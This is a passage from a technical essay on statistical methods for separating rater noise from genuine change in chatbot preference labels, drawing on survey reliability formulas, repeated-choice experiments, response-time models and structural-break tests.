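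Fixed effects are the standard remedy. The developer gives each rater and each comparison its own constant:

log-odds of choosing the cautious answer = a_i + b_j + g_t

Here a_i is rater i's usual leaning, b_j is the usual pull of comparison j, and g_t is the shift that all raters share in week t. In the example, nurses get a high a_i and students a low one. Each group chooses the same way in December as in January, so the estimated shift is zero.

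Suppose each rater judges one comparison in January and again in December, and everyone's log-odds of choosing the cautious answer rise by g. Raters who switch to the cautious answer will outnumber those who switch away from it by e^g to 1, or about 1.55 to 1 if g is 0.44. The ratio doesn't depend on raters' usual leanings, because these cancel out. If only the pool of raters has changed, switches in the two directions should balance.

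The method needs some raters to work in more than one week. If every rater works for one week and then leaves, a week in which raters judge more cautiously than they usually do looks the same as a week staffed by cautious raters. Similarly, *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that ordinary scores are comparable only between items connected by a chain of comparisons. Here, raters who work in several weeks connect those weeks.

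Each label also needs its rater's identity attached. Without it, an average of 0.65 could come from a uniform pool or from an even mix of nurses and students. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't reveal hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

Even with complete records, fixed effects can't separate the effect of outside events from the effect of experience on the job, because each calendar week is also a week of experience. Suppose outside events raise every rater's log-odds by 0.01 a week, and experience raises them by another 0.01. We would observe only the total rise of 0.02 a week. The split matters when the company hires new raters, since only the part due to outside events will already apply to them.

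### Which assumptions can a developer check?

| Confusion | Assumption that resolves it | Can the developer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or a constantly moving preference | The preference moves little between labels | Partly: labels can show that a limit is too low, but not that it is high enough |
| Lower consistency or changed values | Lower consistency shrinks all log-odds in proportion | Partly: obvious comparisons expose random clicking, but some habits stay hidden |
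| | Values don't all shrink in proportion | Not from choices alone |
| New raters or changed minds | Raters differ by constant amounts, and many work in both periods | Yes, if labels carry rater identities |
| New prompts or changed minds | Comparisons differ by constant amounts, and many recur | Yes, if the developer repeats some comparisons |
| Experience or outside events | New raters start where earlier ones did | Partly: new and experienced raters can be compared in the same week, but the groups may differ in other ways |

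People who model choices reply that all statistics needs restrictions, and that a restriction can be useful even if nobody can prove it. A developer who fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model has already assumed that consistency never changes, a stronger assumption than most of those in the table. Few people are likely to reverse their values between one label and the next, or to come to care exactly half as much about everything.

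Modellers disagree about how far to take this reply. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets both consistency and values vary randomly from person to person, and compares this approach with simpler ones on ten datasets. Hess and Rose object that such a model can fit better just because it is more flexible, without separating consistency from values. Davis, Burton and Kragt show in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* that reported estimates can vary with an arbitrary choice of which quantity to fix. Hess and Rose do accept models that tie consistency to something measured, if researchers take care. For preference labels, that measure could be how long each rater has been working that day.

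The modellers' best point is that many uses don't require separating changes in preference from changes in consistency. A change in consistency doesn't affect the ranking of answers, and it cancels out when trade-offs are calculated. In the first Atlanta sample, allowing consistency to vary changed the estimated value of an hour's travel from $11.45 to $11.44.

Confusing the two matters more in chatbot training, which uses the size of a lead as well as its direction. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard method, in which a penalty with strength τ keeps the trained chatbot close to a reference chatbot. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference chatbot's odds of giving A rather than B by e^(lead/τ). With τ at 0.5, a lead of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4, and a lead of 0.5 multiplies them by only 2.7. The developer should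 correct for a halved lead if it comes from tired raters, but not if the raters now care half as much, because the smaller multiplier then reflects what they want.

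## Can repeated questions separate noise from change?

Asking the same people the same questions again can reveal why their answers change, which collecting more ordinary labels may not. Two interviews aren't enough to tell a guess from a changed mind, but Converse was better able to tell them apart with a third. Sociologists later turned this idea into formulas that estimate how much of the inconsistency comes from noise and how much from change.

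### Three interviews instead of two

James Coleman took up the problem in 1964, and David Heise published a simple solution in 1969. In Heise's model, each answer is a true score plus a random error. Reliability, R, is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from their true scores. Stability, S, is the correlation between people's true scores in two rounds of interviews, or waves. Error weakens every correlation between observed answers by the factor R, so

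r12 = R · S12

r23 = R · S23

r13 = R · S12 · S23

Here r12 is the correlation between answers in waves 1 and 2, and so on. The third line assumes that change has no memory: a person's score in wave 3 depends on their score in wave 2, and wave 1 adds nothing further. Multiplying the first two lines and dividing by the third leaves only R:

reliability = r12 · r23 / r13

Dividing r13 by this gives the stability from the first wave to the third:

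S13 = r13² / (r12 · r23)

Suppose answers in neighbouring waves correlate at 0.80. The correlation between the first and third waves then shows what lies behind that figure.

| r13 | Reliability | Stability, wave 1 to wave 3 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Noise only |
| 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.90 | A mixture |
| 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.64 | Change only |

Noise lowers every correlation by the same amount, however far apart the interviews are, while change builds up with time.

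Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied the formulas to 265 items from the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.92 for facts, 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. About a third of the variation in answers to a typical attitude question was therefore error, which supports the noise explanation. Hout and Hastings also checked the method against facts that can't change, such as the religion a person grew up in. The stability of these facts should be 1, and the estimates for the demographic and religious ones were close to that.

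The model assumes that reliability is the same in every wave, that errors in different waves are independent, and that true opinion in each wave depends on earlier opinions only through the wave just before it. When these assumptions fail, the model can produce impossible estimates, such as a reliability of 10.0, on a scale that ends at 1, for a question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. The formula divides by r13, which in this case can't have been above 0.1. A new president had taken office between the second and third interviews, so confidence in 2006 may have stopped predicting confidence in 2010.

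Smaller failures are harder to notice. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that minor departures from the no-memory assumption can bias the estimates badly. Suppose some people in the table's mixture who had moved by wave 2 drifted back by wave 3, so that the true stability from first to last was 0.95 instead of 0.90. Then r13 would be 0.80, and the formulas would yield only noise and no change. Even without this drift back, the standard error of the 0.90 would be about 0.08 with 100 people, so the result would be compatible with no change.

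Correlations also can't detect a change that is the same for every rater. If every rater becomes more cautious by the same amount, their relative positions don't change and stability stays at 1, so a developer also has to look at the average.

### The same idea for preference labels

A preference label has only two values, so counting disagreements is easier than using correlations. Survey offices have long done this with yes-or-no questions. *The Twelfth Morris Hansen Lecture Simple Response Variance* describes how statisticians extended the standard model of 1964 to three or more repeats.

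Suppose each label has a chance e of pointing the wrong way, and a share q of preferences reverse between two sessions. If a preference hasn't changed, the two labels disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If it has reversed, they disagree when both are right or both are wrong. Putting the two cases together gives

disagreement = 2e(1 − e) + q(1 − 2e)²

If nobody changes their mind within a session, we can estimate the error rate, e, from how often two labels from the same session disagree. If 10% of those pairs disagree, e is about 5%. If 14% disagree after a month, the extra 4 points imply that q, the share of preferences that reversed, is also about 5%. Without the same-session repeats, the 14% could have come from an error rate of 7.6% and no change, or from no errors and 14% of preferences reversing.

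Collecting one label in each of three sessions a month apart would also work. If 14% of pairs disagree after one month, noise alone would still give 14% after two months, and change alone would give 24%. The mixture in this example would give 18%.

This method needs many repeats. With about 530 pairs at each gap, the difference between 10% and 14% would average two standard errors, so a developer would still miss it about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, a developer would need roughly 1,000 pairs at each gap, assuming the pairs are independent.

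The model also allows a preference only to reverse or stay the same. Suppose every rater's chance of choosing the cautious answer moves from 0.60 to 0.70, which raises disagreement only from 45% to 46%. The formula would give a reversal rate of 10%, when all the preferences had moved a little. Counting the direction of the switches is far more informative here, because 28% of pairs switch to the cautious answer and 18% switch away from it. That difference reaches two standard errors with about 180 pairs. The rise in total disagreement would take about 20,000 pairs at each time gap, since the developer has to estimate both rates. Total disagreement is mainly useful for finding changes that cancel out across raters.

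In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot replies to their own past questions, one written with access to notes about them and one without. Ten of the 87 participants came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again. They preferred the same reply in 68% of cases. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. This pattern would be expected from noise, which affects close choices most, but the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors.

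Without same-session repeats, the retest can't separate noise from change. The 32% disagreement rate could come from a 20% error rate with no change in preferences, from 32% of preferences reversing with no errors, or from some mix of the two. Some of the disagreements may also be ties, which the form allowed. Noise is the better guess because three days is a short time for a third of someone's preferences to reverse, but the retest data don't establish this.

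### Errors and true preferences over thirty sessions

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum studies choices that are repeated within a session. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) calls two showings of a choice in the same session replications, and showings in different sessions repetitions. His true-and-error model attributes every reversal between replications to error, but allows true preferences to change between sessions. If the error rate is 10%, the two answers should differ in 18% of replications.

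The model can also fail a test. Let p be the share of sessions in which the person truly prefers A. The four possible pairs of answers then have these probabilities:

- A then A: p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²
- A then B: e(1 − e)
- B then A: e(1 − e)
- B then B: pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

Switches between the two options should be equally common in both directions. If they aren't, preferences probably changed within the session, or the errors weren't independent. Each question can have its own error rate, so the model doesn't assume that people make mistakes equally often on hard and easy questions.

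In the experiment, students chose between gambles with three equally likely prizes, such as a gamble paying $15, $15 or $3 and a certain $10. Each of 12 choices appeared twice in each of 30 sessions, mixed in with other choices and with the positions swapped. The median participant chose the same option both times in 90% of these repetitions, which implies an error rate of about 5%. Birnbaum found evidence that true preferences changed in 14 of the 22 people analysed.

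For 21 sessions, one person contradicted themselves on between one and five of the 12 choices. They then settled on a single pattern and didn't contradict themselves in the last eight sessions. The pattern was circular, in that they chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Someone who looked only at the overall proportions would have seen an inconsistent chooser and missed the change.

Repeated questions also help identify careless raters. Birnbaum included choices in which one gamble was at least as good as the other whatever happened, similar to the obvious comparisons that can expose random clicking. Two people failed about half of these and repeated their own answers only about half the time, so he excluded them. Two others failed all of them but repeated their own answers 99% of the time. They seem to have picked whichever gamble had the narrower range of prizes. A developer who relied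 only on obvious comparisons would have excluded these two, who were among the most consistent people in the study.

Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, add a theory of how true preferences change. In this theory, the weights a person gives to different considerations wander from session to session but stay close to their previous values, and the person also makes errors when choosing. This is drift in the sense used here, and it predicts more reversals between sessions that are further apart. Birnbaum found that relationship in 21 of the 22 students, and it was statistically significant in 15.

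Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, objected to an earlier use of the test behind this result, arguing that its false-alarm rate was unknown and that its results did not replicate within the same participant. Birnbaum answered the first objection by noting that a result he had reported at the 0.05 level came out at 0.047 in Cha and Choi's own simulation, so the test was, if anything, slightly cautious.

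A more serious limit is that the students finished all 30 sessions within two hours. Their choices may have changed because they were getting used to an unfamiliar task, so the results are weak evidence about whether people's standards for a good answer change over a year.

### Kidney choices over two weeks

The kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues was larger and dealt with a subject where people have real values at stake. The researchers invited people to five sessions, spaced an average of 45 hours apart. Each session had 60 choices between two patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents, past violent crimes and the life years a transplant would add. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five.

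Six of the choices came up twice in every session. In the two easiest, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. The order of the features and the side of the screen each patient appeared on changed each time, to make the choices harder to remember.

For each repeated choice, the researchers took the answer a participant gave most often and calculated the share of their answers that differed from it. This response instability averaged between 6% and 20%, and was lowest for the easy choices. The measure understates inconsistency because at most half of a person's answers can differ from their most common one. Someone who answered by coin toss all six times a choice appeared across three sessions would average about 34%, not 50%.

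Instability was higher when a choice was difficult for that participant, when the participant seemed to weigh more features, and when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability isn't just random noise, but that doesn't follow. They measured difficulty by how close the two patients' scores were, and a Bradley–Terry rater with fixed scores will also be least consistent on close choices. If one patient's score is 3 higher, two answers to the same question will disagree 9% of the time; if it is 1 higher, they will disagree 39% of the time. The result is evidence against careless clicking, which would affect easy and hard choices alike, but it fits rater noise very well.

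The study repeats questions both within a session and days apart, as the flip-and-change formula requires. But Keswani and colleagues pool the two kinds of repeat in their results, and their extended version doesn't separate them either. Based on the numbers of participants, the study should contain nearly 10,000 same-session pairs. That is far more than most retests have, although many pairs come from the same people and so aren't independent. The data are public, so someone could compare the two kinds of repeat. Until then, the 6–20% doesn't show how much anyone's preferences changed.

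### How much would noise do to the fitted models?

Keswani and colleagues also measured model instability, their term for disagreement between models of the same participant from different sessions. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 random choices, after correcting for chance.

Sixty labels are too few to estimate the weights of eight features precisely, so two models of the same person would differ even if the person's preferences stayed the same. We can roughly estimate how much they would differ by assuming that the differences between patients are independent and normally distributed, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that the weights never change.

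| Choices that go against the person's own scores | Agreement between two sessions' models | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 89% | 0.78 |
| 16% | 86% | 0.71 |
| 27% | 78% | 0.56 |

These figures use a large-sample approximation, which is probably optimistic with 60 labels, so real models would agree somewhat less. Noise alone therefore makes models considerably unstable, especially for noisier people. It would also make the study's two measures correlate, and their observed correlation was 0.65.

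This affects how to read the four groups into which the researchers sorted participants, by splitting each measure at its median.

| Answers to repeated choices | Fitted models | People | What the researchers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features over time |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
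| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Large changes in the weights of features |

The last group looks like the best candidate for changing values. The main evidence is a correlation of 0.74 between session number and total movement in the weights, which the researchers measured by adding up the squared changes from each session to the next. This sum can't fall, so it would rise with session number even if every change were estimation error.

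The prediction errors are open to the same doubt, because people who answer noisily are harder to predict whether or not their preferences change. A small neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the last group than in the first. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together.

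Elapsed time is a better guide to change, because noise at a constant level doesn't grow. Agreement between two sessions' models fell as the time between them increased. The correlation of −0.12 is statistically significant but small, with elapsed time accounting for between 1% and 2% of the variation in the ranking. In a regression in the extended version, the prediction errors of a model trained on the first session also rose between the 10th later question and the 240th, by roughly 4 percentage points in the least stable group and about 2 points in the most stable group.

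Something changed over the two weeks, though much less than the term "model instability" suggests, and people's values may not have changed at all. The people in the first two groups came to rely on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have worked out what mattered to them or been saving effort. At the end, the five-session participants answered questions about how they had made their decisions, but not about whether they had changed their minds.

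### What response times add

A label usually comes with a piece of information that developers throw away, which is how long the rater took. Two papers from 2026 use it, and both rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. (The "drift" in its name has nothing to do with preferences changing over time.) The model pictures a person gathering evidence about two options. The running total wanders randomly but tends towards the better option at a speed v, the strength of the preference. When the total reaches a boundary at a distance b on either side, the person chooses. A careful person has a distant boundary and a hasty one has a close boundary. The model gives

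log-odds of choosing A = 2·b·v

average decision time = (b/v) · tanh(b·v)

The first line is the Bradley–Terry model, with 2b as the choice consistency. As before, choices alone reveal only the product of b and v. The second line combines b and v differently, so response times and choices together can separate them.

Suppose raters used to choose the cautious answer 70% of the time and now choose it 60% of the time. Decisions should take about 5% longer if the preference has weakened and the boundary has stayed the same, but about 76% less time if the preference is unchanged and raters have become hasty. That difference is large enough for a developer with reliable times to tell the two apart easily.

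Sun and colleagues use a network that infers a person's preferences from example choices. They score each choice as +1 or −1 and divide the average score by the average response time, which gives a number proportional to the strength of the preference. They tested this on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. When the network was given 16 example choices from a kind of person who wasn't in its training data, adding response times raised accuracy from 63% to 71%.

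Their method assumes that the boundary is known and fixed, which matters when labels arrive over months. In the example of the hasty raters, the average choice halves but the average time falls by three-quarters, so the ratio of choice to time doubles. The method's estimate of the raters' preference for the cautious answer would also double, even though that preference hadn't changed.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate the boundary from the data. They prove that choices and response times together reveal the average preference in a pool of anonymous raters, even if each rater gives only one label. A developer could in principle apply the method to each month's data separately to see whether the boundary or the average preference had moved. This would help where raters can't be retested, as on public platforms,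 where a different visitor may judge an anchor item each time it appears.

The main result requires all raters to share one boundary, so an influx of hasty new raters could invalidate it. The boundary estimate also depends heavily on the fastest responses, because people with a distant boundary almost never answer quickly. In a real label stream, the fastest responses probably include many accidental clicks.

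The formulas describe the time a person spends deciding, but someone comparing two long chatbot answers spends most of their time reading. Tired raters may read more slowly or skip to the end, and either would change the recorded time even if their preferences stayed the same. Sun and colleagues accept that response times may be hard to measure reliably, while Echenique and colleagues say that they cost almost nothing to record. Both can be right, because a time that is easy to record may still be hard to interpret.

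### What a retest can't settle

Memory can bias retests, because people who remember their first answer tend to repeat it, especially within a session. Suppose nobody's preferences change and, without memory, raters would contradict their first answer 14% of the time at every gap. If they simply repeat a remembered answer on 29% of same-session repeats, same-session disagreement falls to 10%. After a month they have forgotten their answers, and disagreement is 14%. The formula would then give 5% as the share of preferences that had reversed, the same as in the earlier example.

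Changing the order of the features probably helped hide the repeated questions in the kidney study, because tables of numbers look alike. Two distinctive chatbot answers are easier to recognise, and swapping their left and right positions does little to hide the repetition. Rewording them would hide it better, but then the rater would be judging a different comparison. A developer could put more unrelated comparisons between the two showings, but the rater might tire.

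Repeated questions also require many extra labels. If the company in the running example repeated 5% of its questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues planned, it would get 260 repeats a year. Telling 10% disagreement from 14% takes about 2,000 repeats in all, which would add nearly 40% to its 5,200 labels. Even then, the result would be only an average for the whole pool. For conclusions about one person, *Individual true and error model* notes that experiments often need several sessions of an hour or more each. Retests also cover only the people who come back. In the kidney study, two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, and they may well have been less careful than those who did.

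Even a perfect retest would show only that an answer had changed and stayed changed. Timing can help narrow down some causes. If raters are tired, their old answers should return after a few days off, so a developer could schedule one of the repeats for the first morning back. But this repeat can't distinguish a rater who has adopted a permanent shortcut, such as always choosing the patient with more dependents, from one who has thought hard and decided that dependents matter most, because both will give the same answers after a rest as before it.

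## Can a slow slope be told from a sudden step?

Suppose the company has ruled out noise and knows that its raters moved towards the cautious answer during the year. It still has to work out whether this happened gradually or all at once. This is hard because a slope and a step both start low and end high, so either one can account for most of the variation in data produced by the other.

### Why the shape takes four times as many labels

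Take a steady climb of total size D. Relative to its own average, it runs from −D/2 to +D/2, and the average squared distance from the middle is D²/12. This variance is the signal that a test has to find among the chance variation. The best-fitting single step breaks halfway through the record, with one level D/4 below the average and the other D/4 above it. The step accounts for (D/4)², or D²/16, which leaves

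D²/12 − D²/16 = D²/48

This is a quarter of the signal.

Fitting a line to a step also leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. A step of size D in the middle of the record is always D/2 from its average, so its variance is D²/4. The best-fitting line rises by 1.5D over the record and explains (1.5D)²/12, or 3D²/16, of that variance, which leaves D²/16.

The labels a test needs are inversely proportional to the signal, so ruling out the wrong shape takes about four times as many as detecting the change. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of catching a real effect (80% power),

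labels = 7.85 · p(1 − p) / signal

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where both values come from the normal distribution. In the company example, D is 0.10 and p averages 0.65. Detecting the steady climb takes about 2,100 labels, and ruling out a single jump takes about 8,600. The company has 5,200, which gives it a 59% chance of ruling out the jump. If the preference had instead jumped mid-year, the signal would be three times as large. Detecting the change would then take about 710 labels, and ruling out a straight line would take about 2,900.

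These figures assume that labels are independent, that chance variation stays the same all year, and that the developer tests for a break only at mid-year. Searching for the best break date gives the step more chances to fit a slope by luck, so the real requirement is higher.

The developer can do better by assuming that preferences either climbed gradually or jumped, and picking whichever fits the labels better. With 5,200 labels, this is right about 87% of the time for a climb and 97% for a jump. But real preferences can change in many other ways, so the assumption may be wrong.

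### How sudden is sudden?

A change can also take a few days or a few weeks. The table shows how many labels, spread evenly over the year, a developer would need if the chance of choosing the cautious answer rose in a straight line from 0.60 to 0.70 around mid-year.

| Time the change takes | Labels to detect a change | Labels to rule out an overnight jump |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 750 | 30,000 |
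| 13 weeks | 860 | 10,500 |
| 26 weeks | 1,100 | 6,900 |
| 52 weeks | 2,100 | 8,600 |

A month-long change is easy to detect but almost impossible to tell from an overnight one, because the two differ only during that month. So even if the labels rule out a year-long climb, they don't show that anyone changed their mind overnight. This often doesn't matter, because a developer who treats a month-long change as a step will misjudge only a few weeks of labels. It matters more if the developer wants to know whether a particular memo caused the change.

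Larger changes are much easier to classify, because the signal grows with the square of D. Suppose the whole change came from a quarter of the comparisons, on which the chance of choosing the cautious answer rose by 0.40. About 500 labels on those comparisons would be enough to tell a gradual rise from a mid-year jump, and the company has 1,300. The developer would have to identify the comparisons using a random half of the labels and test whether the change was gradual or sudden on the other half, since using the same labels for both would exaggerate the change.

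### Why an alarm doesn't identify the change

A test designed to find steps will also find slopes. In the company example, a test for a mid-year jump picks up three-quarters of the signal in a steady climb, so it needs about 2,900 labels to detect the climb, compared with 2,100 for a slope test. A developer who ran only the jump test might mistake the climb for a jump.

Econometricians have studied this problem more generally, because they often need to know whether a relationship, such as the one between the money supply and economic output, has stayed the same over decades. They developed separate tests for a single break, for several breaks and for constant small movements. Elliott and Müller (2004), in *Optimally Testing General Breaking Processes in Linear Time Series Models*, proved that the best tests for a wide class of changes all become equivalent as the record grows. This class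 includes rare large changes, frequent small ones, clusters of changes and breaks that take several periods to have their full effect. For all of these, a test's power depends on the average size of the changes rather than their pattern. The published version, *Efficient Tests for General Persistent Time Variation in Regression Coefficients* (2006), reaches the same conclusion.

Their own test helps to explain why. Applied to the company's weekly averages, it would work roughly as follows:

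1. Subtract the year's average from each weekly average and divide by the standard error.
2. Filter out slow movements. Each filtered value is 0.81 times the previous one plus the latest week's change.
3. Compare the variation that remains with the original variation. If the filter has removed much more than chance would explain, the preference has moved.

The filter removes most of a slope and most of a step, and the final number doesn't show which of them it removed.

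The proof does not cover a single break, because it assumes that a longer record will eventually contain more breaks. Elliott and Müller therefore calculated how well the tests detect one break halfway, 70% or 90% of the way through a record. Tests designed for a single break did only slightly better than theirs. When the relationship moved in every period, the other tests needed about 15–30% more data than theirs. Simulations with only 100 observations gave similar results. The proof does not cover a steady climb either, but the three-quarters calculation gives similar results.

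Elliott and Müller conclude that a positive result from a test for a single break "does by no means imply" that a single break occurred. They are discussing changes small enough to be hard to detect, and they note that other methods can count and date large breaks. The company's climb falls between these sizes. The whole signal is 4.4 times its standard error, so a test would almost certainly detect the change, but the part that distinguishes a climb from a jump is only 2.2 times its standard error.

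### One break that looks like constant drift

Analysts can also mistake a single break for constant random movement. Economists argued about this in the 1980s, when many thought national output followed a random walk, the model Glickman used for players' scores. In a random walk, every shock has a permanent effect. The alternative was that output fluctuated around a steady trend and always returned to it. In the standard tests, the random walk (or "unit root") was the default, and economists looked for evidence against it.

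If a series fluctuates around a trend that has broken once, the standard tests can't reject a random walk, however long the record. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, developed tests that can, by allowing for a one-time change in level or slope under both the random-walk and trend explanations. Perron applied them to a well-known collection of American economic series, with a drop in level at the crash of 1929, and to post-war output, with a change of slope after the oil shock of 1973. The tests rejected the random walk for most of the series. By Perron's account, those two events were the only shocks with lasting effects, and the other fluctuations were temporary.

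Developers who track preferences could make the same mistake. In the company example, a single jump of 0.44 in the cautious answer's lead has the same total squared movement as 51 weekly movements of 0.062. Fitting a random-walk model to a record with one jump can therefore produce a substantial estimate of weekly drift, even though the preference was constant for all but one week. Estimating the amount of movement, as Glickman does, gives good evidence that scores moved but weak evidence that they moved gradually.

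Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had treated the break dates as known in advance. People remember 1929 because of what happened to the economy, so the choice of date depends partly on the data being tested. A developer who plots the labels, notices a rise in week 27 and then tests for a break in week 27 has the same problem. The usual threshold for the test statistic, 3.8, is valid if the developer took the date from an old memo before looking at the labels. If the break could have come at any time in the middle 70% of the record, the correct threshold is nearly 9.

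### Models with both drift and jumps

Models of dated comparisons have mostly assumed that preferences change either smoothly or, like the model of Li and colleagues, in steps. A preference could also drift a little every week and jump once or twice a year. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, developed a method called DeCAFS for data of this kind. Applied to weekly averages, its model is

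average_t = level_t + noise_t

level_t = level_(t−1) + small random movement + jump (usually zero)

noise_t = φ · noise_(t−1) + fresh noise

The last line allows noise to carry over from one week to the next, as it might if the same tired raters worked several weeks in a row. Such noise is called autocorrelated, and φ measures how much carries over.

DeCAFS finds the path with the lowest total penalty, which includes a penalty for missing the data and one for every movement the path makes. If the drift has a typical weekly size s, a movement of size m adds either m²/s² as drift or a fixed penalty as a jump, whichever is smaller. If drift typically moves the company's average by about 0.10 in a year, s is 0.014. A standard jump penalty for 52 weeks is 2 · ln(52), or 7.9, so a weekly movement of more than about 0.04 adds less as a jump. The steady climb consists of 51 movements of 0.002, which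 add 1.0 in total as drift, so inserting a jump would not lower the total. A method that allows only steps has to approximate the climb with flat segments, as Han and Lee's rule did.

Romano and colleagues show this with about 4,000 measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole. The readings jump when the probe passes from one layer of rock to another, but they also fluctuate within each layer. A standard step-only method reported far too many changes, and raising its penalty only partly fixed this. DeCAFS gave a much more plausible set of layers with its default settings.

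Allowing for drift makes real jumps harder to find. If the preference never drifts, every week before and after a jump helps to reveal it. If the preference drifts, distant weeks contain little information about its level just before and just after the jump. Romano and colleagues show that the total information about a jump then has an upper limit, however long the record. For a jump of size J and a weekly standard error σ, with no carry-over in the noise and fairly slow drift, the limit is about

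J² / (2 · s · σ)

For the company's jump of 0.10, this is about 7.5, compared with 57 if the preference never drifts. Since the penalty is 7.9, DeCAFS would report the jump only about half the time. Ten more years of labels wouldn't help, but collecting four times as many each week would roughly double the limit, because it would halve σ.

The developer doesn't know s or φ in advance. Romano and colleagues estimate them from the differences between observations taken different lengths of time apart. Drift makes these differences grow steadily with the gap, while the effect of autocorrelated noise levels off. The three-interview studies use the same contrast to separate noise from change. In the company example, the variance of the differences would rise from 0.0047 for neighbouring weeks to 0.0075 for weeks 15 apart. One year of weekly averages is too short a record to measure this rise reliably.

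Romano and colleagues warn that strong drift and strongly autocorrelated noise produce very similar data. Confusing the two has little effect on the jumps DeCAFS finds, but it can distort the estimated level between jumps. For preference labels, the method might therefore date a change of instructions correctly but leave the developer unsure whether the smaller movements came from the raters' preferences or from noise.

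They also tested the method on smooth waves, which its random-walk model doesn't describe exactly. It placed jumps more reliably than a method that allowed for autocorrelated noise but not for drift. On slow waves with no jumps, however, it treated the wave as autocorrelated noise in about half of the simulations, and so reported more false jumps. Fixing φ at zero would solve this if the developer knew that the noise didn't carry over. Otherwise, even a model that allows for both drift and jumps can report steps when the change is smooth.

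Outside evidence can show whether the jumps are real. Romano and colleagues tested DeCAFS on gene activity along a bacterial chromosome, where biologists expect both small drifts and large shifts. They compared the estimated changes with the gene starts and ends predicted by other software. DeCAFS matched the predicted ends better than an earlier method designed for such data, but its results for the starts were mixed. A developer could similarly compare estimated jumps with a dated log of new instructions, new raters and changes to the labelling form, as long as whoever kept the log did so without looking at the results.

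### A smooth pool made of sudden switches

All of these methods describe whatever series the developer gives them, and a pool's smooth average can hide sudden switches by its members. When every rater makes the same jump of size D, but on different dates, the average is

starting level + D × share of raters who have switched

If switches are spread evenly over the year, the pool's curve is a straight line, and if they cluster around June, it is S-shaped. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts the psychologist William Estes's warning that an average learning curve could come from infinitely many sets of individual curves. The slope of the pool's curve depends on how widely the switch dates are spread, so it doesn't measure how fast anyone changed.

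In memory experiments where people recall a series of lists and one list keeps coming back, their average recall of that list improves gradually. *Revisiting Hebb* (2026) fitted a model that estimates what share of people learn the list, when each of them starts and how fast they improve. In the fitted model, people started learning after a delay and then improved faster than the average suggested. Two experiments with different average curves differed mainly in how many people learned and when they started, while learning speed was similar. The model assumes that each learner has a starting point, so it isn't a neutral test for sudden change. The estimated curves also still rise over several repetitions rather than in a single step.

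A developer may find the shape of a change much easier to see in individual raters' records. Suppose the company has 40 raters who each supply 130 labels a year. Five of them reverse their preference overnight, each in a different month, and their chance of choosing the cautious answer goes from 0.10 to 0.90. The other 35 don't change. The pool's average rises from 0.60 to 0.70 in five steps of 0.02, which are too small to see in weekly averages with a standard error of 0.05. But a few dozen labels from a rater who reversed near the middle of the year would be enough to tell the reversal from a straight climb.

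If all 40 raters instead made a small jump, each on a different date, the individual records would be too short to show it. The developer could fit one model to all the records, with a separate jump date for each rater. That would combine the evidence, but the model would have to estimate 40 dates from very little information about each.

### Gradual, sudden or careless?

Animal experiments supply much longer individual records of two-way choices. In one set of experiments, mice saw a visual stimulus and had to indicate which side it was on. Neuroscientists fitted three kinds of model to the choices, which correspond fairly closely to drift, steps and rater noise:

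- In the gradual model, the weight a mouse gives to the stimulus and its bias towards one side change a little from trial to trial.
- In the switching model, the mouse has a few fixed strategies and changes abruptly between them.
- In the lapse model, the mouse always follows the same rule but has a constant chance of ignoring the stimulus on any trial.

The switching model is a hidden Markov model, in which the researcher sees the choices but has to infer the strategy behind them. In *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025), each strategy has its own weights for the stimulus and for other influences, such as recent choices and rewards. After every trial, the mouse keeps its current strategy with probability a. A strategy lasts 1/(1 − a) trials on average, which is 50 trials if a is 0.98.

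The researchers compared the gradual and switching models by how well they predicted choices left out of the fitting. With three strategies, the switching model predicted better for all 37 mice in the main dataset. It also predicted better for four other mice and, with four strategies, for all 15 mice in a second dataset. In the main dataset, one strategy relied heavily on the stimulus, and the other two favoured the left or the right. Strategies typically lasted for tens to hundreds of trials, and mice often switched several times in a session.

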